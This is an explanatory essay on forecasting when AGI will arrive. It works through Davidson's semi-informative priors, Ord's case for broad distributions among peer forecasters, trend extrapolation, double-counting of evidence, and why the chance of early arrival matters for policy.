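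This casts some doubt on the common complaint that AI forecasters keep pushing back their dates. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, and treat this tendency as a bias. It probably often is, but a sound forecast will also move later for as long as AGI fails to arrive, and it can move by more than a year per year. Forecasters with early medians could make it easier to tell the two apart by publishing now the date they will give in 2032 if AGI has not arrived.

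### Forecasting without looking at AI

Davidson mainly wanted to find out what someone who knows almost nothing about how AI works should believe. Such a person might have gone into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and heard once a year how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that may never have happened before. After n failed years, it gives a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) for the next one. By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for the following year was 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%. However, the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. The estimate for 2036 is high partly because the rule starts from such an absurdly high chance.

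Davidson replaces the rule with a more flexible one that has four inputs:

- the year in which serious attempts began;
- what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year;
- the chance that the first attempt succeeds, written 1/γ;
- how quickly failures should lower that chance.

With Davidson's usual setting for the last input, the formulas are

chance in the next year = 1 ÷ (γ + n)

chance within the next m years = m ÷ (γ + n + m − 1).

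Davidson chose γ by looking at comparable projects. The median completion time for one list of 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build is 75 years. Inventions that change the nature of work as much as AGI would are much rarer. Davidson settled on γ = 300, with a range from 100 to 1,000, and admits that the arguments for it are weak. With 64 failures, γ = 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

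Calendar years may be the wrong unit, because AI research uses far more people and computers now than it did in 1970. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 8% if one attempt is instead a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, and to 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computation behind the largest system. Davidson combined the three versions, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reweighted everything to account for the failures so far. This gave 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the same calculation gives about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, so the median falls after 2100.

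One objection is that research builds up in stages, rather than consisting of independent attempts that might each produce AGI. Davidson tested versions in which several parts all have to be in place, and after a few decades they agreed with the simple version to within a factor of two. But those versions don't include an assumption about how many parts are still missing. If three independent parts are missing, and each has the 20% chance by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives, the chance of getting all three by then is 0.8%. That figure is so low largely because the parts are assumed to be independent.

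### How far the prior should yield

Davidson offered these figures as a starting point and expected people to move away from them as they became more confident in specific evidence. This kind of prior is of little use when we can measure how far we have come towards a goal and how fast we are moving, as with the number of transistors on a chip. The time-horizon trend gives only a partial measurement of this kind for AI, because nobody knows which horizon amounts to AGI.

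Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. Raising that chance to 20% would require specific evidence that is about five times more likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 than in one where it doesn't. Raising it to 50% would require evidence about twenty times more likely.

A factor of five seems easy to defend. In 2021, Davidson thought the gap between existing systems and AGI was a reason to put the probability of AGI in the next few years below the prior. Since then, AI has proved famous theorems, earned more than $100 billion a year in revenue and begun to do day-long software tasks. We would expect much of this if AGI were coming by 2036, but it would have been surprising in most worlds where AGI was still a century off. A factor of twenty is harder to defend, because a world where AI masters checkable work and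 then stalls for decades could have produced nearly all the same results.

The prior also applies to the slow route, because if today's methods fail, forecasters will know little about what comes next, rather like the person in isolation. The calendar version of the prior then gives a chance of about 0.3% a year, a tenth of the 3% in the illustration. Large budgets, many more researchers and help from existing AI all justify a higher figure, but nobody can say precisely how much higher. At 1% a year, a forecaster who gives the trend route a 20% chance has a median of 2073. This argument defends long timelines better than most, but it supports a date well past 2050.

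### When equally good forecasters disagree

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord starts his argument for broad distributions with the forecasters instead of the technology. A narrow forecast gives little weight to the possibility that a peer will see the question more clearly, and Ord points out that among equals, the peer will half the time.

He suggests that it would be reasonable to average the 2023 remote-work forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. If we simplify by assuming a constant yearly chance for each forecaster and weight the three equally, the combined median is about 11 years, or 2035, and the 80% interval runs from about 1 year to 74. The combined median is much earlier than the 19-year average of the three medians because nearly all of Kokotajlo's probability falls within the first decade or so.

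Ord's "half the time" is true of two people who are equally reliable, so whether it applies here depends on whether the two sides are peers. The forecasting record gives neither side much reason to dismiss the other. Superforecasters tripled their probability of AGI in under four years, while progress in 2025 ran at about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 older predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

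The premise is weaker when we know something about reliability. Suppose one forecaster gives the trend route 90% and another gives it 10%. If they are equally reliable, a third person should say 50%. If the first is three times as likely to have the better judgement, the answer is

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%,

and the median in the illustration moves from 2034 to 2031. The forecasts that have come due are mostly about benchmarks and revenue, so they justify unequal weights for the next few years more than for the date of AGI.

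Peers may also make the same mistakes because, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives. Counting distinct arguments would therefore be a better way to set the weights than counting experts.

Ord's conclusion holds up reasonably well despite these problems. Unequal weights shift the middle of the combined distribution, but it stays broad unless one side gets almost no weight. The distribution can also have a hump in the next few years followed by a long, low stretch. A single smooth curve with a median in the late 2030s would hide that hardly anyone expects AGI to become more likely around then.

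### Where ignorance puts the median

Ignorance about when AGI will arrive widens a forecast's distribution in both directions, so it is not a reason to prefer 2050 to 2030, though people often defend 2050 as the humble, moderate choice because AGI is very hard to predict. The table keeps the median at 24 years, or about 2050, and widens the range around it, using a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

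| 80% interval | Chance within 5 years | Chance after 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 48 years | 0.2% | 2% |
| 5 to 120 years | 11% | 19% |
| 2.4 to 240 years | 19% | 27% |

Someone who really has no idea when AGI will come can't be 99% sure that it won't come within five years.

Doubt about the route can also move the median, by more for some forecasters than for others. Someone certain of the slow route has a median near 2050. If they allow a 20% chance that they are wrong about the route, their median moves seven years earlier, to 2042. Someone certain of the trend route has a median in late 2029, and the same 20% of doubt moves it only one year later, to late 2030. The doubt has a larger effect on the year by which they are 90% sure of having AGI, which moves from 2036 to about 2050.

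A defender of 2050 could still reply that ignorance may favour late dates, since Davidson's prior is meant to describe ignorance and its median falls after 2100. That is fair, because most ambitious technologies take a long time and we should need some evidence before expecting one within three years. But anyone who starts from that prior and forecasts 2050 has already moved at least fifty years because of evidence about AI. They should explain why that evidence is strong enough to move them to 2050 but too weak to move them to 2040.

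### Which trend, and for how long

The trend route requires choosing which trend to extend, and the choice isn't obvious. The time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, but from 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months on average. The recent rate reflects the latest information, but it covers a shorter period, so a temporary burst could explain it.

One crude way to weigh them is to apply Laplace's reasoning to the trends themselves. If something has lasted n months and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it lasts another m is roughly

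n ÷ (n + m).

The fast pace has lasted about 20 months. It would have to last another 46 months to reach 200,000-hour tasks by September 2030, and the formula gives that a 30% chance. Progress has been at least as fast as a doubling every seven months for nearly eight years. It would have to stay that fast for a little under eight more years to reach the same tasks in mid-2034, and the formula gives that about a 50% chance.

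Davidson warns against relying on this formula, which gives a month-old building only even odds of standing another month, though most buildings last for decades. The formula also leaves out what we know about AI. Automated research could extend the fast pace, while limits on spending and chips could end it. Still, the result is a useful check against assuming that the latest doubling time will hold indefinitely or that it is about to fail.

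An argument that the trend will slow before AGI needs a cause and an approximate year. The fact that every exponential ends is weak support for a late date, because the trend could end after AGI as easily as before it. The best candidate for a cause is slower growth in computing power from around 2030. If the yearly chance of reaching AGI by the trend route falls to a quarter of its former level at the end of 2030, the illustrative median moves from 2034 to 2037 for a forecaster who gives that route a 50% probability, and from 2042 to 2044 for one who gives it 20%. The shifts are modest because, with a three-year median, the trend route has probably succeeded or failed by the end of 2030.

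Delays are another common reason for adding years. Douglas Hofstadter suggested in 1979 that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take this rule into account. His example was computer chess, where a machine world champion had seemed ten years away for more than ten years. Hofstadter's law is a good correction for a plan built from a list of steps, because people leave out the steps that go wrong. But the labs' failed training runs, late chips and abandoned ideas have already slowed the trend that METR measured, so adding the usual allowance counts those delays twice.

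The law does apply to steps the measurements don't cover, such as turning a model that passes tests into a product that can do every desk job, so a forecaster might reasonably double the trend route's three years to six. With 50% on the trend route, this moves the overall median from 2034 to 2037. Even a generous allowance for delay therefore changes the median less than the choice between putting 20% and 50% on the trend route.

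### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios, so a forecaster who treats related results as independent can easily become overconfident. Suppose someone gives the trend route a 20% chance of being right, then sees two results that are each four times as likely if it is right. If the results are independent, the combined ratio is 16, the probability rises to 80% and the median moves to 2030. If the second result was bound to follow from the first, the probability stays at the 50% it reached after the first, and the median stays at 2034. If the second is still 1.5 times as likely after allowing for the first, the probability is 60% and the median is 2032.

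Much of the evidence for early dates overlaps. METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's capabilities index and the mathematical proofs all depend on models from a handful of companies, which train them on tasks with checkable answers. If that training works well only on such tasks, all three measures will rise together without showing much about progress on other tasks. Together they are worth closer to one and a half independent pieces of evidence than three. The Remote Labor Index adds more independent evidence because people judge the results of its freelance projects.

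Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction platforms and computing-power models all show it. This agreement strengthens the signal only to the extent that the methods are independent, and the people behind them follow much the same news.

The evidence for late dates overlaps too. Small effects on GDP, little change in employment and slow reorganisation inside companies may all occur because today's AI can do only part of most jobs. A sceptic who treats them as three separate reasons for doubt is double-counting. So is a forecaster who gives the trend route less weight because AI can't yet learn on the job and then also moves its median later for the same reason.

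### The early years and the median

The median can be a poor guide to what to do now. A forecast that gives the trend route a 20% probability and the slow route a 2% chance of AGI each year has a median of 2050, the same as the expert panel's. But it puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at about 15%, compared with roughly 6% on the panel's forecast. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm, but only if AGI arrives before 2030. The programme is worth funding if that chance is above 10%, so a government using the first forecast should fund it and one using the panel's should not.

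Ord compares a minister who picks the most convenient plausible date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because it may not come until the event is under way.

Acting early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply, and that nobody can measure how much useful research such rules discourage. They prefer measures that are useful no matter when AGI comes, such as expertise in government and the ability to test new models.

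A broad distribution is also a reason to keep starting slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. Emergency planning is urgent at those odds, but most five-year projects are still well worth starting.
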